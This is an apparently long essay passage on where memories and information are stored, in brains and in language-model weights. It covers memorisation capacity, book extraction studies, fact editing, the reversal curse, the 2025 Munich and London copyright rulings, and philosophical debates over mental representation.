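Neuroscientists also disagree about which physical change stores the information. In *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Mace sorts the candidates into molecules, synapses, and structures larger than a single cell. The psychologist Randy Gallistel has long argued that molecules inside cells store the information, because he thinks the brain has to store quantities in a form that later computations can read.

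One of his main examples is the desert ant, which wanders in search of food and then runs almost straight back to its nest. Suppose an ant walks 40 metres east and then 30 metres north. Its nest is now √(40² + 30²) = 50 metres away. If the ant walks another 20 metres east, the direction and distance home both change, and it has to add the new stretch to what it has already stored. A disposition to run 50 metres in a certain direction wouldn't be enough, because the ant needs the earlier distances for the new calculation.

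Gallistel doubts that a synapse's strength can do this job. It usually reflects many past events, so no later process can recover one particular distance from it, just as no one can tell from the −2 in the Hopfield network which patterns produced it. Because cells already keep information in DNA and have machinery for reading it, he suggests that they may also store remembered quantities in molecules of some kind.

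Many neuroscientists would reply that an ant can keep a running total in the continuing activity of a group of cells. Such activity could plausibly hold a total for a short trip, but it is less likely to hold the locations of seeds that a bird buried months earlier. The bird might instead store those locations in a pattern of connections that other circuits can use, and Gallistel's argument doesn't rule that out. The argument shows that the brain must make stored quantities available for calculation, but not that it keeps them in molecules.

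More direct evidence comes from cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues (2014) stimulated one set of nerve fibres leading to a cell in a ferret's cerebellum, then stimulated a second set after a fixed delay. After many repetitions, stimulating the first set alone made the cell pause its firing at about the time the second stimulation would have come. Different delays produced differently timed pauses. The researchers concluded that the cell itself had learned the delay, because they had stimulated its inputs directly and the signal contained no record of its length.

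The memory of Ryan's amnesic mice survived the loss of the extra synaptic strength, which also fits Gallistel's view. But Ryan and colleagues attributed this to the pattern of connections between cells, and their results don't favour molecules over connections.

The ferret result is harder to explain by connections alone, but it doesn't show that the cell stores the delay as a readable quantity. The cell may have changed so that it pauses after 200 milliseconds without containing anything that another process could use as the number 200. To support Gallistel's stronger claim, researchers would have to find the molecule, alter it, and show that the cell's pause moves to a predicted new time. They would also have to show that some other process uses the same stored value, for example to compare two delays.

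## Information stored in the weights of neural networks

Neuroscientists disagree about which physical change in a brain stores a memory. In a trained language model, the weights clearly store whatever the model has kept from its training text, but it is much less clear how much they store or which of the billions of weights store a particular fact.

Training can leave information in weights without copying any text into them. Suppose a toy model completes "The capital of Australia is" with either "Canberra" or "Sydney". It has one weight, w, and gives "Canberra" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Before training, w is 0 and the probability is 50%. Each time the training program reaches the correct sentence, it increases w by 1 minus the current probability. After three encounters, w is about 1.17 and the probability is about 76%. If the programmer then deletes the sentence, the model will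 still favour "Canberra". Unlike the cook's scar, the change affects later behaviour in a way that fits its cause. In a real model, each weight contributes to many sentences, so a single weight is much harder to interpret.

A model can also get a fact from its context, the text it processes during one run. The context includes the user's question, any documents the user adds, and what the model has written so far. If a user pastes in a story in which Australia has moved its capital to Perth, the model can answer "Perth". Its activations carry that information temporarily, but its weights don't change, so in a new conversation it will say "Canberra" again. Some systems also search for documents and add them to the context. In a 2026 ruling on news reports, the Delhi High Court contrasted text that a model generates from learned patterns with documents that a system retrieves when it answers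 (Remfry & Sagar, *ANI v. OpenAI*, 2026).

### How many bits a weight can hold

A model can produce a sentence from its training text without having memorised it. For example, a model that can do arithmetic may give the value of 2¹⁰⁰ correctly whether or not that number was in its training text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) therefore separate memorisation from generalisation, which is what a model has learned about the process that produced the text.

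To measure memorisation alone, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, the units in which language models process text, and each token was equally likely to be any of 2,048. One token therefore contains log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and a sequence contains 704. After training, they calculated how many bits it would still take to specify each sequence with the model's help. If a model gives a sequence a probability of p, this number is −log₂ p. If it is 104, for example, the model has memorised the other 600 bits.

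They added up these savings and repeated the test with more and more sequences. The total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Researchers usually call weights "parameters" when they count them. At that rate, a model with a million parameters could hold about 5,100 of the sequences. Each parameter took up 16 bits in the computer, so most of that space wasn't used to memorise sequences. Doubling the space to 32 bits per parameter raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

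The number of bits stored per parameter depends on the task and the training. Allen-Zhu and Li earlier found about 2 bits per parameter for invented biographies when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.0 to 3.4 bits for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained to adjust an existing model.

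Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, challenge the assumption that capacity grows in proportion to a model's size. They made up random facts in the form "Paris, capital of, France" and looked for the narrowest transformer (the usual design for language models) that could memorise them all. The width it needed (the length of its activation vectors) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They think earlier researchers missed this by training their models too briefly and tuning too few settings.

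The count leaves out the table that gives each person, place or relation its own vector, which makes a few weights seem able to hold an enormous amount. For the largest set, 49,920 facts containing about 700,000 bits, the rest of the model had 4,617 parameters. Without the table, each of these would have had to store about 150 bits, far more than fits in a 32-bit number. The table made up 99% of all the parameters. When Basareh and colleagues counted all the parameters, capacity levelled off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to the older estimates.

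Larger models also memorise a sentence after fewer exposures. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that large models can memorise a random sequence after one presentation, and that practice on random sequences helps a model memorise new ones faster.

A model doesn't have room in its weights to store everything it was trained on. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. They measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter in models with at most 20 million parameters. If that figure holds for the larger model, its weights could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, or one part in 2,000 of its training text, and text can't be compressed enough to close that gap.

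### How much of a book a model has stored

An average capacity doesn't tell an author whether a model has stored her book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested this for 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of 50 smaller probabilities, one for each token:

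p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even if the model gives every correct token a 90% chance, the product is only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if the product was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They repeated the calculation for passages starting every ten characters and worked out how much of the book lay in memorised passages.

The table gives this share for three stricter thresholds and two novels, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*.

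| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

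All three models had both books in their training data. In most models, most of the 200 books showed about as much memorisation as *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from the whole collection, but it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*.

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the results in the table, even for a model that writes fluent English. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on four books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage passed the test. With those exceptions, no passage in one of the books had even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of having its 50 tokens reproduced.

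However, the test can miss stored text. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was recoverable from Llama 3.1 70B with a 50-token cue, but nearly 80% was recoverable with an 800-token cue. The weights were the same in both tests, so a low score shows only that a particular cue didn't bring the text back.

A long cue also makes it unclear how much of the answer came from the context. Cooper and colleagues avoided this problem for *Harry Potter* by giving Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the first chapter and letting it continue, dropping the oldest text as new text arrived. Soon the context contained only the model's own output and chapter headings that the program inserted. The model still produced nearly the entire book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1, so the wording must have come from the weights.

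Repetition helps explain which texts a model memorises. People quote *Harry Potter* all over the internet, for example, so the same passages can appear many times in training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that models reproduce more of their training text when they are larger, when the text occurs more often in training, and when the prompt is longer. When Morris and colleagues trained models on enough web text with duplicates removed, the models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. Training choices matter as well. About 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was recoverable from Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 4% to 6% from two models of similar size by other developers.

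Commercial models can store books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from one model, but most of its experiments on eleven in-copyright books recovered no more than 10% of the text.

### Locating and editing single facts

If the weights hold a fact, it might have a place there. Between 2021 and 2023, many researchers looked for that place in the feed-forward layers, which process the activations for each token separately. Mor Geva and colleagues (2021) described such a layer as a store of associations. Each unit has one set of incoming weights, its key k, and one set of outgoing weights, its value v. For an activation vector x, the layer computes

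output = f(k₁·x) v₁ + f(k₂·x) v₂ + …

Here k·x is the unit's weighted sum of its inputs, and f sets negative sums to zero or close to it. A unit whose key matches the input adds its value to the output. Geva and colleagues found that many keys responded to recognisable patterns in text, and that values could make particular next words more likely.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes later research as showing that specific "knowledge neurons" are responsible for individual facts, which researchers can locate and edit. The best-known evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), who gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and disrupted the activations for the landmark's name until the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored activations one place at a time. Restoring those in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, did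 the most to recover the answer, and the feed-forward layers there seemed especially important.

They next changed the weights of one such layer, so that a model would, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Suppose W is the layer's outgoing weights, k is the pattern that reaches them when the model processes "Eiffel Tower", and v is the output that leads to "Rome". In its simplest form, the edit is

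W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The new weights turn k into exactly v. They also change the outputs for other patterns, in proportion to how much those patterns overlap with k. If k is (1, 0), the output for (0, 1) doesn't change, but the output for (1, 1) shifts as much as the output for k does. Meng and colleagues used a version that changes the outputs for common patterns less.

Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) tested the natural explanation that the edit worked because it changed the place where the model stored the fact. They edited facts at different layers and found that a layer's apparent importance for a fact, measured by restoring activations, barely predicted how well an edit there would work. They could often change a fact by editing a layer where it didn't seem to be stored. They also tried variants of the task, such as erasing a fact. In one variant, a layer's apparent importance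 was related to the edit's success, but knowing only which layer was edited predicted success far better.

One likely reason is that restoring activations shows where information passes during a run, which may not be where the weights store it. Each layer also adds its output to a running total, so an edited layer can supply "Rome" even if the information that produced "Paris" is still stored elsewhere. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control the answer, but not that it was the only or even the main place where the model stored the fact.

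Later researchers asked what an edit changes. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that edited models could repeat a new fact but did very badly on questions that combined it with another. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) found similar failures, and got better results by leaving the weights unchanged and stating the new fact in the context. Success rates for repeating new facts were also partly due to how the models were tested. Many evaluations supplied the correct beginning of an answer while the model was producing it. When Wanli Yang and colleagues (2025) let models write their own answers, success fell from over 90% to under 40%.

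### Stored in one direction

Unedited models can be just as inflexible. Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B", such as a person's name followed by a description. The models could often produce the description when given the name, but when given the description, they were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. Berglund and colleagues called this the reversal curse. They found a similar gap for real people in GPT-4, which named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but named the celebrity, when given the parent, only 33% of the time. For example, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but often couldn't say who her son is.

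The toy model with one weight makes this less surprising. Its training raised the probability of "Canberra" after "Australia" without changing the probability of "Australia" after "Canberra". The feed-forward account has the same asymmetry, because a key retrieves a value but not the reverse. The Hopfield network's connections, by contrast, work equally in both directions.

The models had stored something, since they could produce B from A. But anyone who understands that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother can use the fact starting from either person. The stored information was tied to one order of words, so a correct answer in that order was poor evidence that the models could use the fact more widely.

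The failure affects statements that a model has stored in its weights during training. Berglund and colleagues noted that models can reverse a statement when it is in the context. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2025) tested both cases with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a later commercial model. It answered reversed questions almost perfectly when the statements were in its context, but its accuracy was near zero when it had only been trained on them. Adding rephrased and reversed versions of the statements to the training text largely solved the problem.

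We can't easily tell from ordinary questions whether the newest models still have this limitation. The Tom Cruise example is no longer a good test, because people have since discussed it online in both directions. A model that reasons at length might also answer by listing famous actors and recalling each one's mother, which requires only the stored direction of the fact. A fair test has to use new facts and training text that the researcher controls. Basareh and colleagues trained models on relations that hold in both directions, such as being siblings, and found that the models needed less width for these than for unrelated facts. But the training data included both directions, so the models never had to work out a missing one.

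### Two judgments on storage

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London ruled within a week of each other on whether a model's weights can be a copy of a copyrighted work.

GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Both sides accepted that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training. OpenAI argued that its models don't store specific texts but reflect patterns in the whole training set. According to BananaIP's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability*, OpenAI also argued that a model produces only probabilities, and that the user's prompt and a partly random choice of words determine the output.

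The Munich court ruled mostly for GEMA. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, it held that fixing a text in mathematical form, including as probability values, can count as copying it. GEMA didn't have to show where in the weights the lyrics were, only that simple questions such as "What are the lyrics to the song [title]?" led the model to produce recognisable lyrics that were too long and complex to be a coincidence. These questions contain no lyrics, so the wording didn't come from the prompt, as was also the case when Llama regenerated *Harry Potter*. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* adds that the judges refused to apply an exception for text and data mining because it covers temporary analysis, not lasting copies inside a model.

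OpenAI appealed. In April 2026, Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026) reported OpenAI's objection that the judgment was based on a misunderstanding of AI models. According to OpenAI, the models don't store copies of their training data that someone could simply retrieve.

In London, Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that any training took place in the UK. It also dropped its claim about the generator's output after Stability agreed to block the prompts concerned. The remaining question was whether the model, made abroad and supplied in the UK, was an "infringing copy". According to BananaIP's *Images Copyright and AI Getty Vs. Stable Diffusion*, Getty argued that the weights were a transformed version of its photographs, and Stability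 replied that they only encoded statistical relationships.

Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP* reports that the judge held that an infringing copy must at some point have consisted of, contained or stored a copy of the work. She found that Stable Diffusion never had. Training on copies changed the weights, but in her view that didn't make them a copy.

The two courts seem to have defined storage differently. The Munich court counted a text as stored if a simple cue could make the model reproduce it, while the London court required the model to contain a copy, and having learned from one wasn't enough. The courts also had different evidence, since the Munich judges could compare the lyrics with the model's output, but Getty had dropped its claim about output. The London finding therefore doesn't show that image generators never store pictures. Nicholas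 Carlini and colleagues (2023) had already recovered about a hundred near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion, after testing 350,000 of the images that occurred most often in its training data. A court with similar evidence about a particular photograph might have decided differently, even using the London judge's definition.

Getty received permission to appeal on 16 December 2025 (Mondaq, *Getty Images v. Stability AI*). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). On 23 November 2026, Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* still described the appeal as ongoing.

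The Munich court also applied its approach to music. Rath (2026) reported in July, in *Klage der Gema*, that Suno, a company whose AI generates songs, has to pay damages. According to *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the journalists' union newsletter The Freelance, the court again found that the model had memorised works, and compared it to JPEG and MP3 files. This comparison counters the common argument that weights can't store a work because they don't list its parts, since a JPEG stores a picture without listing the colour of every pixel. The comparison is less apt in another respect, because a JPEG file always yields the same picture, while the same weights yield many different outputs and reproduce a particular work only in response to a suitable cue.

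Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect copyright law to settle on a practical test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. By that test, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains *Harry Potter* but not *Sandman Slim*. The test may be sensible for deciding copyright liability, but it doesn't reliably show what information the weights store. Adding a filter against song lyrics makes them harder to extract without changing the weights. Removing the filter would make the lyrics accessible again, much as light restored the fear response in Ryan's amnesic mice.

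## What follows from denying one meaning

In Munich, OpenAI argued that its models reflect patterns in their training data and don't store specific texts. Psychologists have made similar claims about the brain for much longer. Some have concluded that, because the brain keeps no copies or pictures of things, it doesn't represent them at all.

### The argument in steps

A simple version of the argument goes like this:

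1. The brain contains no inner pictures.
2. Representations are inner pictures.
3. So the brain contains no representations.

If "representation" means "inner picture" throughout, the argument is valid, but the conclusion only repeats the first step and gives no reason to doubt that the woman's thought about her kitchen windows is about her kitchen. If "representation" means any state with content, the conclusion is much stronger, but the second step is false, because the sentence "my kitchen has three windows" has content and isn't a picture. The argument seems convincing only to someone who reads the word narrowly in the second step and broadly in the conclusion, a mistake philosophers call equivocation.

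Suppose a taxi has no printed map, but a phone on the dashboard shows the route. Someone who uses "map" to mean a printed sheet can truly say that there is no map in the taxi. He would make the same mistake if he concluded from this that nothing in the taxi can show the driver the way.

Someone could instead defend the second step as a theory that only pictures can have content, because one thing can be about another only by resembling it. That would not be equivocation, but the theory is hard to believe, since the word "church" refers to churches without looking like one. Doubts about resemblance are old. Slezak (2001), in *Representation*, quotes Descartes, who thought the problem was how images in the brain let us perceive the qualities of objects, not how they resemble those objects.

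The Hopfield network stored two patterns without a copy of either, so a memory need not be a stored copy. The parallel argument that the brain stores no memories because it contains no stored copies therefore fails too.

### Eight cases

If content, picture-like layout and stored information are independent, there should be examples of all eight combinations of having or lacking each one. The table gives one example of each combination. "Picture-like layout" here means only that spatial relations in one thing match those in another, whether or not one stands for the other.

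| Case | Content | Picture-like layout | Stored information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brain state that gives the direction from hand to cup during a reach | yes | no | no |
| Stable Diffusion's grid of activations, partway through an image | yes | yes | no |
| The map inside Toto, a robot that explored offices | yes | no | yes |
| A holiday photograph in a drawer | yes | yes | yes |
| A crease in a sheet of paper | no | no | yes |
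| A footprint in mud that nobody ever sees | no | yes | yes |
| Driftwood that happens to lie in the shape of a map | no | yes | no |
| The firing pin in a gun | no | no | no |

Toto's map was a network with one node for each landmark, such as a wall or a corridor. The links recorded which landmarks were next to each other, but the nodes weren't arranged like the office. The footprint counts as stored information because the mud keeps the shape of the foot, and rain will later fill the print to make a foot-shaped puddle.

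The entries for content are the easiest to dispute. Ramsey discusses a car that gets round an S-shaped track because its wheels turn to follow a small S-shaped model inside it. He thinks the model represents the track, since the car succeeds by using the match between them. Tonneau replies that a key opens a lock because their shapes match, yet nobody thinks a key represents a lock. Ramsey could answer that a key works by meeting the lock, whereas the model takes the place of a track that the car can't detect. Tonneau sees that as a reason not to call the model a representation, because the car knows nothing about tracks. The two agree about the model's layout and how the car uses it, so examining the car more closely wouldn't settle their disagreement.

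### What depends on what

If no brain state has content, there are no inner pictures in the brain either. The parts of an inner picture stand for parts of a scene, and standing for something requires content. The visual cortex would still have its map-like layout, but the layout wouldn't be a picture of anything, just as a piece of driftwood can have the right shape for a picture without being one.

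Inner pictures are one kind of content, so denying all content rules them out, but denying inner pictures doesn't rule out other kinds of content. Similarly, a drawing with no squares may still contain other rectangles.

Denying lasting storage doesn't rule out all content either. Someone who forgets everything within a minute can still see a cup and misjudge how far away it is. But she would lose many thoughts, such as those about a kitchen she isn't in. On theories that explain content by learning, an animal that kept nothing from its experience would also lack the contents that depend on learning.

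People disagree about whether stored information must have content, partly because "information" has the two senses that Vilarroya noted. A crease stores information in Shannon's sense without being about anything, while stored information in the other sense has content by definition. Both sides can agree that experience changes the brain and that the change affects later behaviour. Hutto and Peeters, for example, can deny that memory traces have content and still accept that the brain stores information in Shannon's sense.

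The two sides disagree about whether the trace behind the cook's memory of a blue pan could itself be wrong, so their dispute is about more than a word.

### Skinner and Epstein on copies

B. F. Skinner mainly objected to the idea of inner copies. In *The Origins of Cognitive Thought*, Skinner (1989) raises the regress objection that someone would still have to see the copy. He then describes representations as another version of the same idea, perhaps with a digital copy in place of an analogue one. According to the summary of *Behaviorism at fifty* (Skinner, 1984), an organism doesn't create duplicates of the world, and when we dream of wolves, "not even representations of wolves are there".

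Skinner mistakenly moves from denying inner pictures to denying content. If the brain creates no duplicates, a dreamer has no picture of a wolf in her head, but her dream can still be about wolves and can still differ from a dream about sheep.

Skinner's remarks on memory also deny less than they seem to. In a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2020) reproduces, he accuses cognitive scientists of misusing the metaphor of storage. He says people change with experience but don't store copies of it "as representations or rules". His example is a rat that gets food by pressing a lever. Cognitive psychologists would say the rat has learned that pressing the lever produces food, but Skinner thinks this sentence only describes the apparatus, and that the experience has simply changed the rat. He is probably right that the rat has no such sentence in its head. But the change came from the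 rat's experience, outlasts it, and makes the rat press the lever again, which is enough for it to count as stored information.

Skinner also has an objection that doesn't depend on copies. He thinks that explaining behaviour by inner states is incomplete, because we still have to say which past events produced those states. This is a reasonable demand, but an explanation that mentions only past events is also incomplete, because those events can affect the rat today only through something they left behind in it. Skinner leaves the sensory part of behaviour to physiologists, who are among the scientists that find talk of representations useful.

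In one of Skinner's own examples, someone waiting for a bus mistakes a truck for one, steps forward and reaches for a coin. Skinner would explain this by her past experience, in which the same actions were rewarded when a bus came. But that history also gives a reason to call her step a mistake, because stepping forward wasn't rewarded when a truck came. Some versions of teleosemantics use this sort of history to determine a state's content.

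The psychologist Robert Epstein reached a wide audience with similar ideas. In *The empty brain*, an essay published in the online magazine Aeon in May 2016, he writes that people are not born with representations, memories or images, among other things, and never develop them. Downes (2016), in a post of the same title on his education website, begged readers to read the essay and called any article about learning that uses such concepts fiction.

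Epstein's main evidence is a classroom exercise. He asks a student to draw a dollar bill from memory in as much detail as possible, then to draw another with a real bill in view. The drawing from memory is much worse, although the student has seen dollar bills thousands of times. Epstein concludes that nobody will ever find a representation of a dollar bill in the brain, because there isn't one.

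The exercise is good evidence that the student has no detailed copy of the bill to consult, but not that she stored nothing. Epstein himself says that if she had never seen a dollar bill, her first drawing would probably not have resembled the second at all, and that seeing bills changed her brain in a way that lets her visualise one. That change is stored information, even without a copy. The drawing also has content, because it is of a dollar bill and could not be wrong about the bill otherwise.

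His example of a real representation, a photograph of his cat stored on a computer as about a million bytes, also weakens his argument. Those bytes aren't laid out like a cat, so Epstein doesn't think a representation must be laid out like the thing it represents. He does think a system must be able to move it around and copy it exactly, as a computer does with a file. The brain may well have nothing of the kind, but many states have content even though they can't be moved around or copied exactly.

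Epstein adds that two people at the same concert will change in different ways, because each brain already has its own structure. If so, researchers can't expect to find the same trace of Beethoven's Fifth in everyone. But different traces can still store the same information, just as two people can write down the same address in different handwriting and both use it to find the house.

Epstein's favourite example is catching a fly ball. Michael McBeath and colleagues proposed in 1995 that a baseball player runs so that the ball keeps moving in a straight line in her view, relative to home plate and the background, rather than calculating where it will land. Epstein calls this account completely free of representations. The player needs no model of the ball's whole flight, but something in her still has to respond when the line begins to curve, and make her speed up or slow down. If that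 response comes at the wrong moment, she may run to the wrong place. Ramsey might still argue that the state that triggers the response works only as a switch, but that would be an argument about what makes a state a representation, and Epstein doesn't give one.

### Gibson on direct perception

The psychologist James Gibson argued in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979) that the light reaching a moving observer contains much more information than a still picture. As she walks, for example, nearby trees move across her view faster than distant hills. He thought observers pick up such information directly, without first building an inner picture and filling its gaps from memory.

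David Lee, who built on Gibson's work, gave a well-known example in 1976. Suppose a ball of width s is at a distance d and approaches at a constant speed v. The angle it takes up in the player's view is roughly s/d, and this angle grows at a rate of sv/d². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

(s/d) ÷ (sv/d²) = d/v

which is the time until the ball arrives. A ball 0.2 metres wide, 10 metres away and approaching at 5 metres per second takes up about 0.02 radians. That angle grows by about 0.01 radians per second, so the ratio gives 2 seconds. The player doesn't need to know the ball's size, distance or speed.

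This is a good argument against supposing that perception always needs a detailed model of the scene, but it doesn't show that perceptual states have no content. If someone inflates a balloon in front of her, it also grows in her view, and she may flinch as if it were about to hit her. A follower of Gibson can say that she would have noticed the difference if she had moved her head, but she still got something wrong before she moved.

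"Direct" can mean that we don't perceive the world by perceiving something else inside us. Slezak traces this idea to the 17th-century philosopher Antoine Arnauld, who objected to Nicolas Malebranche's theory that the mind sees ideas and not things. Slezak quotes a historian who reads Arnauld as holding that ideas are acts of the mind that represent the world, not objects between the mind and the world. So someone can reject inner objects and still hold that perception has content. Gibson's case against inner intermediaries is compatible with that position. He makes the slip only if he takes this case to show that perceptual states are about nothing.

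Salay, in *Representation*, draws the stronger conclusion that perception isn't representational. When an angry dog barks at her, she writes, she moves away without comparing it with other dogs in her memory or concluding that it is dangerous. This counts against a chain of inner reasoning. But if the barking came from a loudspeaker behind a hedge, she would be moving away from a dog that wasn't there, and we would naturally say that she misperceived the situation. Salay also argues against content on grounds that don't depend on the dog example, namely that nobody has explained in naturalistic terms how a state comes to represent anything.

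### Brooks's robots

In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks's laboratory at MIT built Herbert, a robot that collected soda cans from offices. Herbert kept no information for longer than three seconds, and its modules sent each other no messages. One module drove the robot until its arm faced a can. The arm's module started the reach when it detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke a beam of light between its fingers, so a person could also hand Herbert a can.

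Herbert found its way back without a map, an approach Brooks summed up by saying that the world is its own best model. Its rules specified, for example, which way to turn after going through a door southwards. It used one set of rules when its fingers were apart and another when they were closed around a can, whereas another robot might have relied on a stored note saying "can collected".

He made his case in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). The robots are good evidence that some useful behaviour needs no central model of the world and very little storage, but they don't show that nothing in them has content. If Herbert's fingers had closed on a coffee mug, the robot would have carried it home as if it were a can.

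Despite the title of his paper "Intelligence without Representation", Brooks didn't reject all representations. According to *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, he later complained that critics had misread him that way. He had rejected explicit representations of goals and the kinds of representation that AI researchers traditionally used, but he allowed partial models of the world. Toto, a robot that Maja Mataric built in the same laboratory, used a network of landmark nodes as its map. When Toto had to go to a landmark, activity spread from that landmark's node to the node for the robot's current position, where it indicated which way to go without a central program reading the map.

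The philosopher Andy Clark gives the best-known reply to those who draw a more general conclusion. He calls some problems "representation-hungry" because solving them requires information that isn't available in the surroundings. Salay's examples include remembering a PIN at the supermarket, planning for several possible futures and regretting something one did. The PIN isn't displayed anywhere, so the shopper can't respond to it the way Herbert responded to a can that was present. Animals seem to solve such problems too. Salay cites experiments in which scrub jays, which hide food, appear to remember what happened, where and when.

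Clark's reply supports representation in the sense of content and, in the case of the PIN, stored information. It doesn't support inner pictures, since the shopper may remember the number as a string of digits or as a movement of her fingers.

### The steam-engine governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used James Watt's governor, a device that kept a steam engine at a steady speed, to argue that cognition may not need representations. The engine's flywheel turned an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a weight at the end. When the engine sped up, the arms swung outwards, and a linkage partly closed the steam valve. When the engine slowed down, the arms fell and the valve opened.

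If we ignore friction and the weight of the linkage, then at a steady speed the angle φ between each arm and the spindle satisfies

cos φ = g / (ω²l)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second, and l is the length of the arm. With arms 0.4 metres long, the angle is about 47° at 57 turns a minute and 60° at 67 turns.

An engineer could also build a governor that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and then adjusts the valve. Van Gelder pointed out that Watt's governor doesn't work through a sequence of steps like this, because the speed affects the arms while the arms affect the speed. The formula also holds only once the system has settled. If the load on the engine suddenly increases, the speed drops before the arms fall. He thought the mathematics of continuous change describes this relation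 better than the concept of representation, and that the same may be true of cognition.

William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed. As Slezak reports, Bechtel thinks representation involves a thing represented, a representation and a user. In the governor, these are the speed, the angle of the arms and the mechanism that works the valve. When the engine's speed changes, the arms are briefly still at an angle suited to its previous speed. This delay doesn't refute Bechtel, because a representation can be wrong.

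But this defence may count too many things as representations. A gun that goes off when dropped has also malfunctioned, yet nobody says its firing pin misrepresented the trigger. Tonneau thinks van Gelder and Bechtel disagree because they have different conceptions of representation. He quotes Haselager, de Groot and van Rappard (2003), who complain that cognitive science can't keep using core concepts that allow opposite answers about a machine as simple as the Watt governor.

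Neither author confuses pictures with content. Both ask whether the arms stand in for the speed, and nobody thinks the arms are a picture of it. Van Gelder's argument is weak where it generalizes from a governor to minds. *Embodied cognition as analog computation* (2018) calls it too hasty to reject representation because of intuitions about simple systems like this one. It suggests comparing cognition instead with the MONIAC, a machine that models a national economy with flowing water. Like the governor, the MONIAC works by continuous change, but its amounts of water stand for amounts of money. A system can therefore work by continuous change and still have content, although in this case people supplied the content.

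### Brette on neural coding

In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019), the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that when researchers say a neuron "encodes" something, the code often depends on details of the experiment that the neuron's activity doesn't carry.

Suppose the response of a cell in the retina equals the brightness of a light multiplied by 0.8 if the light is green and by 0.4 if it is red. An experimenter who always uses a brightness of 100 can tell the colours apart, because the response is 80 for green and 40 for red. Outside the experiment, a green light with a brightness of 50 also produces a response of 40. The experimenter can decode the colour only because she knows the brightness, which can't be worked out from the cell's response alone.

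Brette adds that a code is informative only to someone who already knows what its symbols refer to. He also objects that a spike count is an experimenter's measurement over some period, whereas in the brain each spike has its effects at a particular moment. He concludes that theories of how the brain works can't be based on the idea of a neural code.

This conclusion is about what an observer can decode, and Brette doesn't deny all content on that basis. He thinks perceptual systems build an internal model from the relations between an animal's actions and what it senses. Researchers who study neural codes can reply that the brain compares many cells, and that a second cell with a different sensitivity could help separate colour from brightness. Researchers can also intervene on the brain, as when stimulating area MT shifted monkeys' judgements of motion. Such results counter the objection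 that a code is useful only to an observer, but they have to come from the brain area in question.

### Hutto, Myin and Tonneau on content itself

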